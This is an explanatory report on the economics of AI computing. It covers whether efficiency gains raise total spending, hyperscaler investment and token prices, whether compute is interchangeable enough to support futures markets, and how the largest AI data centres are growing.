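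The performance effect is that a better algorithm also makes large training runs more productive. If an algorithm needs a third of the computation, a developer with $100 million can match a model that used to cost that much for $33 million, or spend the full sum on a model that would have cost $300 million before. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main design changes to work at the largest scales, so these changes give leading developers a reason to train bigger models. Other techniques, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, mostly help more developers catch up.

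Whether the developer should then spend more depends on how a model's value grows. If the developer spends C on training and the algorithm's efficiency is A, the run delivers A × C of effective computation.

- If value is b × ln(AC), an extra dollar earns b/C. The developer should stop at C = b, whatever A is, so better algorithms give a better model for the same money.
- If value is b × √(AC), the best budget is b<sup>2</sup>A/4, so doubling efficiency doubles spending.

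The performance effect therefore occurs only if value grows faster than the logarithm of computation. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, and that the economic value of added intelligence is "super-exponential". If both statements are true, efficiency raises training budgets. The first describes a well-documented pattern, but the second is a prediction by the head of a company that sells AI.

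The substitution effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI relative to wages raises the amount of AI that employers use, relative to labour, by 2 per cent. AI's share of spending then rises. If σ is below 1, AI and labour are complements and cheaper AI takes a smaller share. Narayanan and Pace write AI's share r of the combined spending as:

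r = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α) × p<sup>σ−1</sup>)

Here p is the price of AI work relative to human work, and α is AI's share when the two cost the same. If total spending stays fixed, the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1 + (σ − 1)(1 − r). This is close to σ while AI's share, r, is small, so Epoch AI's claim about substitution also implies that long-run demand is elastic. Narayanan and Pace suspect that industry leaders talk about Jevons because it is a more popular way of saying that AI could displace workers.

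Epoch AI points out that spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This refutes the idea that efficiency always lowers spending. Efficiency probably contributed to the rise, though this doesn't show by how much. If algorithms needed a third as much computation each year as the year before, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 trillion with methods from ten years ago, and nobody would build it.

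### Computing's share of GDP rose and then fell

The essay also presents the best evidence against its own conclusion. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1 per cent by 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash even though prices kept falling, and by early 2025 spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6 per cent of GDP.

Epoch AI's explanation is that consumer markets filled up. A first mobile phone is very useful, but a second adds little because a person can use only one at a time. New products can restart growth for a while, but each eventually reaches most of the people who want it.

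The fall in computing's share was small compared with the fall in price. Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that computation on ordinary processors became about a hundred times cheaper between 2000 and 2022. If price alone had cut the share from 1 to 0.6 per cent, σ would have been about 0.9, only slightly below the break-even value of 1. This estimate is rough because incomes, products and imports also changed. But it suggests that computing spending can rise or fall as computation gets cheaper, and that a modest change in what computers can do might be enough to change the direction.

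Epoch AI expects that if AI stalled at the level of chatbots, the chatbot market would become saturated too, and further efficiency gains would mainly cut costs. AI agents are less like phones, because one person or company can run thousands at once.

### Could computation take over the wage bill?

Epoch AI's high-end scenario assumes AI that can replace people in every kind of job. Employers would then spend on AI what they now spend on wages. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US GDP, so spending on computation could rise a hundredfold, from 0.6 per cent of GDP to about 60 per cent.

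Computing now receives about a hundredth of what labour does. Under Narayanan and Pace's formula, the price of AI work relative to wages must fall by a factor of 100<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup> for the two to receive equal amounts. The last column uses the 71 per cent annual fall in quality-adjusted token prices on OpenRouter.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in price needed | Years at 71% a year |
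|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10<sup>20</sup>-fold | 37 |
| 1.5 | 10,000-fold | 7 |
| 2 | 100-fold | 4 |
| 3 | 10-fold | 2 |

No one has measured σ for AI and labour across the economy. These answers range from two years to never, the latter because prices can't fall by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. Narayanan and Pace let σ rise from zero as models improve. With the values they suggest as a starting point, σ reaches 1 after 20 years. Those values count only better algorithms. If the growth of effective computation is doubled to allow for more and better chips, σ reaches 1 after ten years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the link between computation and σ is their assumption.

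A larger problem is that people may still have to do some jobs. Suppose AI can do tasks that now earn 80 per cent of wages, people must do the rest, and the two groups of tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.5. When AI costs as much as people, 80 per cent of spending goes to AI. This share falls to 29 per cent when AI is a hundred times cheaper, and to 4 per cent when it is 10,000 times cheaper. Most of the spending then goes to the remaining human work because it is scarce. The upper case therefore requires AI that can do nearly everything, as Epoch AI assumes.

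Even then, not all of the money would go on computation, since part of what customers pay for AI covers electricity, staff and profit. If land, energy or raw materials became the main bottleneck, their owners would also take a larger share. So 60 per cent is best read as a ceiling under full automation. A much smaller rise, to 3 per cent of GDP, would still bring computing to three times its peak share in 2000.

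### Spending and use since DeepSeek

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Between January and October, they also raised their planned spending for the whole year.

| | Planned for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | As of October ($ billion) |
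|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–740 |

The same companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, the year before the DeepSeek sell-off, so the total has nearly tripled since then. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

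The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals more than 2 per cent of US GDP. Some of the money goes to buildings, warehouses and sites abroad. Even if only half of the total bought computers for use in the United States, these four companies alone would spend more than the 1 per cent peak of 2000.

Use has grown faster still. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, doubling about every ten weeks. OpenRouter is a young, small marketplace. In the first half of 2025 it handled about 45 trillion tokens in total, while Google's AI models were processing about 980 trillion a month by the middle of that year, according to Litowitz and colleagues. But OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than Google's, so its growth doesn't seem unusual.

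Zhang and colleagues estimate that revenue at the largest AI developers has grown more slowly than OpenRouter's, at about threefold a year for OpenAI and 4.5-fold for Anthropic, compared with 10- to 30-fold for OpenRouter's paid traffic. If the two developers' quality-adjusted prices fell by 71 per cent a year, as on OpenRouter, the amount of AI they sold at constant quality would have grown 10- to 15-fold a year. If all of that growth was a response to lower prices, the price elasticity of demand was about 2, far above the short-run estimates, most of which are near or below 1.

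This figure overstates the price elasticity, because much of the growth came from models that could do new things. On OpenRouter, a model one standard deviation more capable (about a year's progress at the frontier) gets roughly 15 times the share of tokens, while halving a model's price multiplies its share by perhaps 1.6 to 4. These numbers measure choices between models, not total demand, but they make it likely that better models also drew in new work.

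Competition gives developers another reason to keep spending. A leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, and rivals' newer models take about four fifths of what it loses. A developer that used a more efficient algorithm to cut its training budget would save money but soon fall behind. Developers therefore have to keep investing even if total demand is inelastic, at least as long as their investors are willing to pay.

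### Why did requests get longer?

Between March and October 2026, the average request from a coding agent on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens to 118,000. Agents might have been reading more files, testing their work more often or keeping longer records of what they had done. If the price per token fell at the quality-adjusted rate over those seven months, the cost of a request still rose by about 40 per cent.

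Prices were falling at the same time, so this looks like rebound. Zhang and colleagues tried to test that by comparing tokens per request across models with different prices, but they couldn't establish even the direction of the effect. Their elasticity estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.19, depending on the method.

The main difficulty is again quality, because people give long, complicated tasks to the most capable models, which also tend to cost more. To separate the two effects, researchers need something that changes prices without affecting the tasks people choose. Zhang and colleagues tried using the release of DeepSeek's models, but other models' prices barely moved. The same method gave similar results in 26 different eight-week windows, so the results reflected lasting differences between expensive and cheap models rather than the effect of DeepSeek. In the end, they assumed that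 price does not affect the length of a request.

Falling prices may still have contributed. Agents also became able to work longer without losing track of a task, which would have lengthened requests at any price.

### What happened with optical fibre

Rising use does not guarantee that investors get their money back. *Jevons or DWDM?*, from the newsletter divergentcompute, gives the example of the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid between 1996 and 2001. During those years engineers learned to send many colours of light through one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground by ten to a hundred. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash that followed, but revenue per fibre collapsed. The newsletter doesn't give sources for its figures, although the outline of the story is well known.

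Companies had also expected far too much traffic. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that traffic roughly doubled each year in the late 1990s, a rate that multiplies it by 8 in three years. Telecoms executives spoke of a doubling every hundred days, which would multiply it by about 2,000 over the same period.

A network company can go bankrupt even as its traffic grows. Suppose a company borrows to build a cable that carries 100 units of traffic at $1 each. New equipment then raises its capacity to 1,000 units, and its competitors' capacity also rises tenfold. The company's traffic grows to 400 units, but with so much idle capacity the price drops to 10 cents a unit. The company now earns $40 instead of $100, and its debt hasn't changed.

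Better algorithms are AI's close equivalent to the new fibre equipment. They let every installed chip produce more tokens, so capacity can grow much faster than the number of chips. If demand didn't keep up, owners would compete to fill idle machines and prices would fall towards the cost of electricity.

Unlike fibre owners' revenue, which collapsed with their prices, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have so far multiplied while quality-adjusted prices fell. They have grown 3- and 4.5-fold a year, respectively, faster than the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI estimated grew 2.6-fold in a year. Cloud companies also report strong demand (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*).

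The weak point is the level of revenue. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI earned about $11.6 billion in 2025 and spent about $16.3 billion on computation for research and for answering requests. Investors covered the difference. Part of the cloud companies' growth is therefore money that AI developers raised rather than earned, and it could shrink quickly if investors lost confidence. Chips also have to earn their cost sooner than fibre. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spread their planned 2026 spending over the six years that Microsoft and Google allow for servers, it would cost them about $120 billion a year, before electricity and staff. (The true figure is lower, because buildings last longer.)

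Divergentcompute proposes testing whether revenue rises more than tenfold when prices fall tenfold. That test is stricter than necessary, because it requires a price elasticity of demand above 2. Revenue rises as prices fall if the elasticity is above 1, and a data centre pays off if its revenue covers its costs. A better warning sign would be idle chips together with falling revenue per chip.

### How the assumed elasticity changes a forecast

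*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* adds AI computing to GCAM, a model of energy use and the economy. In its baseline for the United States, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10 per cent of the country's electricity. The paper then varies one elasticity at a time:

| Assumption changed | Values tried | Change in electricity use by mid-century |
|---|---|---|
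| Price elasticity | 0.2 to 1.2 (baseline 0.7) | within 5% |
| Income elasticity | 1.6 to 3.5 (baseline 2.5) | −56% to +146% |

The forecast for 2050 ranges from about 370 TWh to more than 2,000 TWh depending on the income elasticity, which is the percentage rise in demand for each 1 per cent rise in income. According to the paper, AI demand responds weakly to price and strongly to income.

The result about price follows from the design of the paper's test. The energy needed per computation never falls in these runs, so the price of computation barely changes. With a constant elasticity, demand is proportional to Y<sup>η</sup> × P<sup>−ε</sup>, where Y is income, η the income elasticity, P the price and ε the price elasticity. Changing ε by 0.5 changes demand by 5 per cent only if the price moves by about 10 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the results for η imply that income grows about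 2.5-fold. The model combines a large rise in income with an almost constant price, although in reality the price of computation has fallen much faster than incomes have grown.

The picture changes if computation gets cheaper. Suppose its price and the energy it needs both fall tenfold by 2050, about 9 per cent a year, and everything else stays as in the baseline:

| Price elasticity | Computation | Spending on computation | Electricity in 2050 |
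|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.6 | × 0.16 | 130 TWh |
| 0.7 | × 5 | × 0.5 | 420 TWh |
| 1.2 | × 16 | × 1.6 | 1,320 TWh |

The highest forecast is now ten times the lowest, and whether spending rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand. The gap between the forecasts would widen if prices fell faster.

The paper also has scenarios in which chips become more efficient, but only the electricity part of the price falls in them. It estimates other costs at roughly two to four times the cost of energy, so even free electricity would lower the price by a third at most, and rebound stays small. When efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use falls to a level that the paper calls implausibly low. One likely reason is that hardware in the model doesn't get cheaper along with energy, although it usually has in the past. The income elasticity then has to account for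 almost all growth in demand, including growth that actually comes from cheaper computation and better models.

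## Is computation one interchangeable good?

Buyers can replace one unit of computation with another only if the two are alike in memory, location and software as well as arithmetic speed, even though any computer can in principle do the work of any other. An hour on one Nvidia H100 is a close substitute for an hour on another in the same rack, but different kinds of chip are often poor substitutes for each other, even for the same number of FLOPs. In 2026 several exchanges hoped to trade computing power much as they trade oil or wheat. American regulators doubted that it was standardised enough and had not approved the first exchange's contracts by mid-November.

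### The case for one good

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any calculation if it had the right instructions. Ordinary computers are machines of this kind, except that their memory is limited. Given enough time and memory, a phone could run any program that a supercomputer runs and get the same answer.

Owners move hardware between jobs. People bought GPUs to draw video games, then to mine cryptocurrency, and now to run AI. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' requests by day and train new models at night. Cloud companies rent out machines by the hour, and their customers rarely know which physical machine does the work. In *AI Token Futures Market*, Xing (2026) argues that tokens are interchangeable too, because an application needs a good answer without much delay, no matter which GPU produces it. Xing points out that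 crude oil from different fields also varies in quality, but oil futures work well.

Turing's result guarantees that a laptop would eventually finish training a large AI model, but a laptop that does a trillion FLOP per second would take about 300,000 years to train one that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. No buyer would accept it in place of a data centre.

### Two chips with equal arithmetic speed

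Suppose two chips each do 1,000 trillion FLOP per second. The first reads 4 terabytes per second from its memory and the second reads 1. Both run a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. To produce the next token, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of parameters and do about 140 billion FLOP. If it handles n requests together, it reads the parameters only once but does the arithmetic n times. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

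time per step = the larger of M / B and n × F / R

Reading the parameters from memory takes M/B seconds, where M is their size in bytes and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The arithmetic for one token takes F/R seconds, where F is the FLOP per token and R is the chip's FLOP per second. For a single request, the arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds on either chip. Reading takes 17.5 milliseconds on the first chip and 70 on the second, so both spend more than 99 per cent of the time waiting for memory.

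| Requests handled together | Tokens per second, 4 TB/s chip | Tokens per second, 1 TB/s chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 14 | 4 |
| 100 | 5,700 | 1,400 | 4 |
| 250 | 7,100 | 3,600 | 2 |
| 500 | 7,100 | 7,100 | 1 |

If both chips rent for $2 an hour, a FLOP costs the same on either, but a token costs four times as much on the second chip when there is only one request. With 500 requests at once, a token costs the same on both. The relative value of the two chips therefore depends on the number of requests, even for the same model. This calculation leaves out the text of each conversation, which a chip must keep in memory and read separately for every request. With long conversations, a token might cost more on the second chip no matter how many requests there are.

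Real chips differ in the same way, though less drastically. Nvidia rates its H200 at the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but the H200's memory is about 40 per cent faster and holds about 75 per cent more. The choice of measure also affects worldwide totals. Epoch AI put the yearly growth of AI chips at 2.6-fold by arithmetic speed but 4.6-fold by capacity to run agents.

### Links, distance, software and failures

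A chip can have too little memory to run a model on its own. A model that takes up 70 gigabytes doesn't fit on a chip with 48, so the owner has to split it between two chips that constantly exchange intermediate results.

The links between chips matter most in training. If groups of chips each train a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on different data, they have to combine their corrections after every step. At two bytes per parameter, that means exchanging at least 140 gigabytes. This takes about 3 seconds over a network running at 400 gigabits per second and about 19 minutes over a household connection running at one gigabit per second. Thousands of gaming PCs may have as many FLOP per second as a data centre, but they can't replace it for this kind of training unless developers find ways to exchange far less data.

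Distance adds delay that faster chips can't remove. Light in optical fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to reach a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and come back. Someone waiting for a long answer won't notice, but an agent that makes 50 requests to a distant database, one after another, spends five seconds waiting. The law can also limit where computation is done. European privacy law restricts the export of personal data to countries without comparable protection, so a hospital may have to turn down cheap computing abroad.

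Software also ties buyers to particular chips. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Engineers can rewrite these programs for Google's or Amazon's chips, and common programming tools automate part of the work. But a rewritten program may run slowly until someone tunes it for the new hardware.

Finally, buyers care whether a machine keeps running. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every four or five hours. A training run can recover from failures by saving its progress regularly, so it can also use cheap, interruptible spot machines, whereas a hospital's booking system needs machines that stay on.

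### Are specialised chips splitting computing apart?

The economist Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that computing was becoming less interchangeable. For decades, better universal processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. They thought this cycle had begun to reverse. As universal processors improve more slowly, some buyers move to specialised ones. That leaves less money for universal processors, which then improve even more slowly and lose more buyers.

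The rate of improvement matters because a specialised chip costs a lot to design. If new universal chips get 48 per cent faster each year, they catch up with a specialised chip that is twice as fast in less than two years. At 8 per cent a year, they need nine. Thompson and Spanuth used these two rates, the first from the best years of Moore's law and the second from 2008 to 2013, to calculate how many specialised chips a company had to make before the design paid off:

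| Speed compared with a universal chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

"The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology" predicts that computing will divide into a fast lane, for work that suits specialised chips and has a large market, and a slow lane for everything else. Buyers with unusual or varied programs would end up in the slow lane.

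Much of this has happened. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google received about 800,000 TPUs, chips specialised for AI, ten times the threshold for a design that is only twice as fast. Coyle and Hampton found that after 2015 the price of computation fell much more slowly on ordinary processors than on GPUs. Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic have fallen behind other GPU users, because some of Nvidia's newer chips favour shorter numbers. It is less clear that the loss of buyers slowed the improvement of ordinary processors, because the end of Dennard scaling would have slowed it anyway.

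But the fast lane has not split into many small markets. Nvidia sells over 80 per cent of high-end AI chips, according to Xing, and most of its rivals' chips also specialise in multiplying matrices. The work that people do with this more specialised hardware has become more alike. One language model can translate, write code and summarise contracts, tasks that used to need separate programs, so a chip that is good only at running such models serves a very wide range of buyers. Their spending pays for the next generation of chips, and the old cycle seems to have restarted around AI hardware.

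### Tokens from the same model

Companies selling the same open model sometimes charge very different prices, which would be surprising if tokens were a uniform good. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread in prices with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, and found that it reached 1.7 for some open models. Nine sellers charging $1 and a tenth charging $14 would give about that figure.

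The sellers also differ in speed. In 14 per cent of the daily observations, a seller produced tokens more than five times as fast as the slowest seller of the same model. Delays before the first token varied just as much. Sellers differed less in the length of text they accepted, and 44 per cent offered the same maximum. Faster sellers tended to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues found no clear link between price and the other features.

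The link between price and speed suggests that some buyers pay extra for faster tokens from an identical model. This is better evidence that the goods differ than price variation alone, since petrol stations in one town charge different prices for the same fuel, partly because drivers don't compare them all. The coefficient of variation for closed models is close to zero, but this doesn't prove that the goods are the same, because contracts with the developer usually fix the price.

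Tokens from different models are much less alike. Programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play often choose far weaker ones. The share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms trying out alternatives rather than dividing their tasks between models.

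Even a single model from a single seller has more than one kind of token. At the median, an output token costs three times as much as an input token. If output tokens cost $3 per million and input tokens $1, a request with 1,000 input and 100 output tokens costs 0.13 cents, and one with 100 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 0.31 cents. Both use 1,100 tokens, but the second costs 2.4 times as much.

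### Customers who could switch but don't

Customers don't always switch machines, even when switching is easy. Many of the cloud customers in Jin's study kept their older machines, although they had no reason to do so related to distance, law or the chip's manufacturer.

It can be sensible for a firm to keep an older machine when a newer one is cheaper. Suppose the firm pays $1,000 a month for its machine, and the newer one would do the same work for $800. If testing and moving the software takes $8,000 of an engineer's time, the firm needs 40 months to recover the cost, and an even better machine will probably be on sale by then. A firm with a thousand such machines would recover the same cost in just over a day. Computation can therefore be interchangeable for a large buyer but not for a small one with identical machines.

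### From grain to GPU-hours

Like computation, wheat is not all the same. It varies from field to field, but exchanges made it tradable in the 19th century with standard contracts that fixed the quantity, grade, time and place of delivery, and method of payment, and left only the price open. A buyer could then trade wheat without inspecting it or knowing who grew it.

These contracts developed into futures, in which two parties agree today on a price for a later date. Many futures settle in cash, with one side paying the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index, and no goods changing hands. Suppose a data centre rents out GPUs at $3 an hour and fears a fall in price, so it sells futures at $3. If the index drops to $2.40, it receives 60 cents an hour from the futures, which brings its income back to $3 if its own rent has also fallen to $2.40. But if local customers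 leave and its rent falls to $2.10, it ends up with only $2.70.

An index works best when the traded good is uniform. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gives its preliminary view that computing may still be less fungible, standardised and liquid than goods with established futures markets. Prices vary widely by provider, region and type of contract. The CFTC cites an estimate that the AI hardware installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, but most of the value is in private deals whose prices nobody publishes.

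Defining a standard grade involves a trade-off. A contract for "one H100-hour" covers machines with fast and slow links, in Texas and in Finland, rented for a day or for three years, so the index may move differently from the price a particular company pays. A narrower definition would fit that company better, but fewer deals would meet it. With few deals, a single large provider could shift the index by changing its listed price or by moving its chips to another marketplace. The CFTC asked how an exchange could prevent this.

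Grades of computing also go out of date, while a grade of wheat stays much the same from one decade to the next. If AI chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old will make up only about 16 per cent of the world's computing power. A futures contract on one model of chip would soon cover a small and shrinking part of the market, so exchanges would have to keep replacing it.

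Computation also can't be stored. If a chip stands idle for an hour, its owner can't sell that hour tomorrow. Electricity has the same problem, and Xing cites research in which its price rose to more than a hundred times normal at peak times. Electricity futures exist anyway, so the lack of storage doesn't rule out futures for computation. Computation may also be easier to manage than electricity, because some of the work can wait. A company can postpone a training run overnight when prices are high, which smooths demand much as a stockpile smooths supply.

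### Computing futures in late 2026

CME Group, a Chicago exchange company, planned to list futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026, according to Dina's *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026). The futures would settle against indexes from the data company Silicon Data. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues". It then decided on a further delay of at least 60 days, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, so trading is unlikely to begin before early 2027. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 repeated that report in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) and said the regulator was mainly worried about opaque rental prices and possible manipulation by a few dominant suppliers.

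CME's contracts therefore had no trading volume by then. The prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, and CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, asked why CME's faced such a long review (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). Figures for the underlying market are also scarce. The CFTC asked the public how much computation changes hands in each type of deal, how many parties trade it and what share of prices is public. It had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

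Other companies were still investing. Intercontinental Exchange announced GPU futures with the start-up Ornn, and the exchanges Nodal and Architect applied to list computing futures. Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026) reports that the $45m will pay for price indexes, trading tools and technology for physical delivery. Physical delivery would give the buyer of a contract time on actual machines. This would tie the futures price more closely to real computing than an index can, but the contract would have to specify which machines count.

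Token futures are further off. Xing designed a contract around a "Standard Inference Token" and assessed it against five conditions for successful futures that Deborah Black set out in 1986. Xing considers three met: a large market, a standard product and a lack of other ways to manage the risk. Prices don't yet swing enough in both directions, and demand for protection against price changes is still only potential.

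The claim about a standard product is the weakest. Sellers all quote prices per million tokens, but this standardises the unit, not the quality. Xing also notes that prices for tokens of equivalent capability can differ more than tenfold. In Xing's simulation of a surge in demand, token futures made companies' computing costs 62 to 78 per cent less volatile. A company would gain less if its own model's price moved differently from the standard token's, which seems likely given how much prices differ.

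The Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, also asked the CFTC in October to allow contracts on token prices. *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that such a contract would not be an exact hedge. The filing was a policy proposal, not an application to list a particular contract.

### Chip-hours, FLOP, tokens and finished tasks

How interchangeable computation is depends on the unit in which people buy it.

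| Unit | Good substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour | the same chip with similar links, location and contract terms | a different chip, or the same chip with slow links |
| FLOP | a FLOP of the same precision, if arithmetic sets the pace | any FLOP, if memory or links set the pace |
| Token | the same open model from another seller of similar speed | a token from a weaker model |
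| Finished task | any result that passes the same test | a result that is hard to check |

Of the four, the chip-hour is the easiest to trade, because a contract can specify the chip. The FLOP is useful for estimating how much hardware a training run needs, but it makes a poor unit of trade. Finished tasks can be the most interchangeable to a buyer. If a program passes all its tests, or a proof-checker accepts a proof, the buyer doesn't need to know which model or chip produced it, or whether a person did the work. But tasks differ too much for one standard contract, and checking legal advice or a design may cost as much as producing it.

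Computation is also more interchangeable over longer periods. Within a day, a company can move work only between machines that already run its software. Over several months, it can rewrite programs, test other models and renegotiate contracts. Over several years, chip factories can make AI chips instead of phone processors, and data centres can install different machines in the same buildings with the same power supply. A forecast of next year's prices should therefore treat AI chips, memory and ordinary servers as separate goods, because spare capacity in one won't relieve a shortage of another. For a forecast over ten or twenty years, treating computation as one good is more reasonable, provided the forecaster counts results of a fixed quality rather than FLOP.

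## Will data centres keep getting larger?

Judging by the sites now under construction, the electrical capacity of the largest AI data centre will probably roughly double between late 2026 and 2028. Growth after that depends on whether developers still need to train each model in one place and whether they can get enough electricity. Total computing capacity can keep growing even if individual sites stop getting larger, because companies can build more of them. Some companies are also testing computers in orbit, which may eventually be suitable for answering requests but look much harder to use for training large models.

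### From one room to many, and back

ENIAC filled a room and drew about 150 kilowatts. A single rack of AI chips now draws about 120 kilowatts (van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*). Early computers cost so much that organisations had to share them, and large machines gave better value than small ones. The engineer Herbert Grosch's rule of thumb was that performance rose with the square of the price, so one $2 million computer did twice as much as two $1 million computers. From the 1960s, time-sharing let many people at separate terminals use one machine at the same time.

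The microprocessor reversed this. Manufacturers could make the same chip by the million, so small computers came to offer more computation per dollar than large ones. A desktop computer also responded faster than one reached over a telephone line. Nearly all the rapid growth in general-purpose computing capacity was in small machines, and by 2007 supercomputers made up 0.3 per cent of the total.

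As networks got faster, computing became centralised again, because cloud companies could share servers between customers and leave fewer of them idle. Phones added to this trend, because a small battery limits how much a phone can compute, so apps send the heavy work to a data centre. AI training centralised computing further, since thousands of chips have to work together on one model.

### How large are the biggest sites?

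Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart. It estimates their size in IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers, excluding cooling. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. By November a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

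| Site | IT power, November 2026 (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | outside the top five | |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | outside the top three | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | outside the top three | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | outside the top three | 1,632 | 2028 |

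About 80 per cent of these estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The order also depends on the measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to successive record holders. There were only about ten record holders, and allowing for errors in their estimated size and opening dates gives a range of 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year. The total capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is within that range, so it isn't clear that computing is becoming more concentrated.

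In late March 2026 the largest site had the capacity of about 690,000 H100 chips, or 3.4 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing 3.3-fold a year and the total 2.6-fold, one site would hold all the world's AI computing capacity after about 14 years. Growth in the largest site's capacity would have to slow to the pace of the total well before then.

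### Why training favours one site

Training needs fast links between chips, which are cheapest over short distances inside a building. Buildings on a large site can also share substations, cooling equipment and technicians. These savings probably shrink beyond a certain size, because a large campus is mostly the same building repeated. Very large sites are needed mainly for single training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest run could use 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years if the trend held, more than twice the capacity of any site in mid-2026.

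A developer can split a training run between sites, but this gets harder as the number of chips grows. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. If a developer updated a trillion-parameter model after every 16 million tokens, the largest batch Meta used for Llama 3, each update would take about 10^20 FLOP.

1. Each step takes about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.
2. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed finish it in about 2.4 seconds.
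3. If half of them are at a second site, the two sites must send each other 2 terabytes of corrections (two bytes per parameter).
4. Fibre links that carry 100 terabits per second each way do this in 0.16 seconds, so training slows by at most 7 per cent.

With a million H100s, the training step takes 0.24 seconds, but the sites must still exchange the same amount of data, so the delay could reach 67 per cent. To shorten the delay, the developer can lay more fibre, exchange corrections less often or use larger batches, though beyond some batch size the model learns less per token. In June 2026 Epoch AI said that training across several campuses was uncommon and had been demonstrated only on clusters smaller than the largest.

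### What spreads computing out

The main obstacle to very large sites is getting enough electricity. Securing power for a new AI data centre can take five to 15 years in parts of Britain and North America, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America* (2026). Developers can respond by building several smaller sites where the grid has spare capacity, or by generating their own power off the grid. Companies have announced more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts since 2021, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). The largest proposals include their own off-grid power plants, though many of the announced campuses may never open.

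Answering requests needs much less hardware in one place. Van Berkel estimates that a handful of racks, using less than a megawatt, can run a trillion-parameter model for many users at once. Batches of requests large enough to save energy also fit on a few racks, so a gigawatt site has no advantage from batching. Smaller models can run on a laptop or phone. Being close to users is a weaker reason to spread data centres out, since few people notice the extra delay in a long answer.

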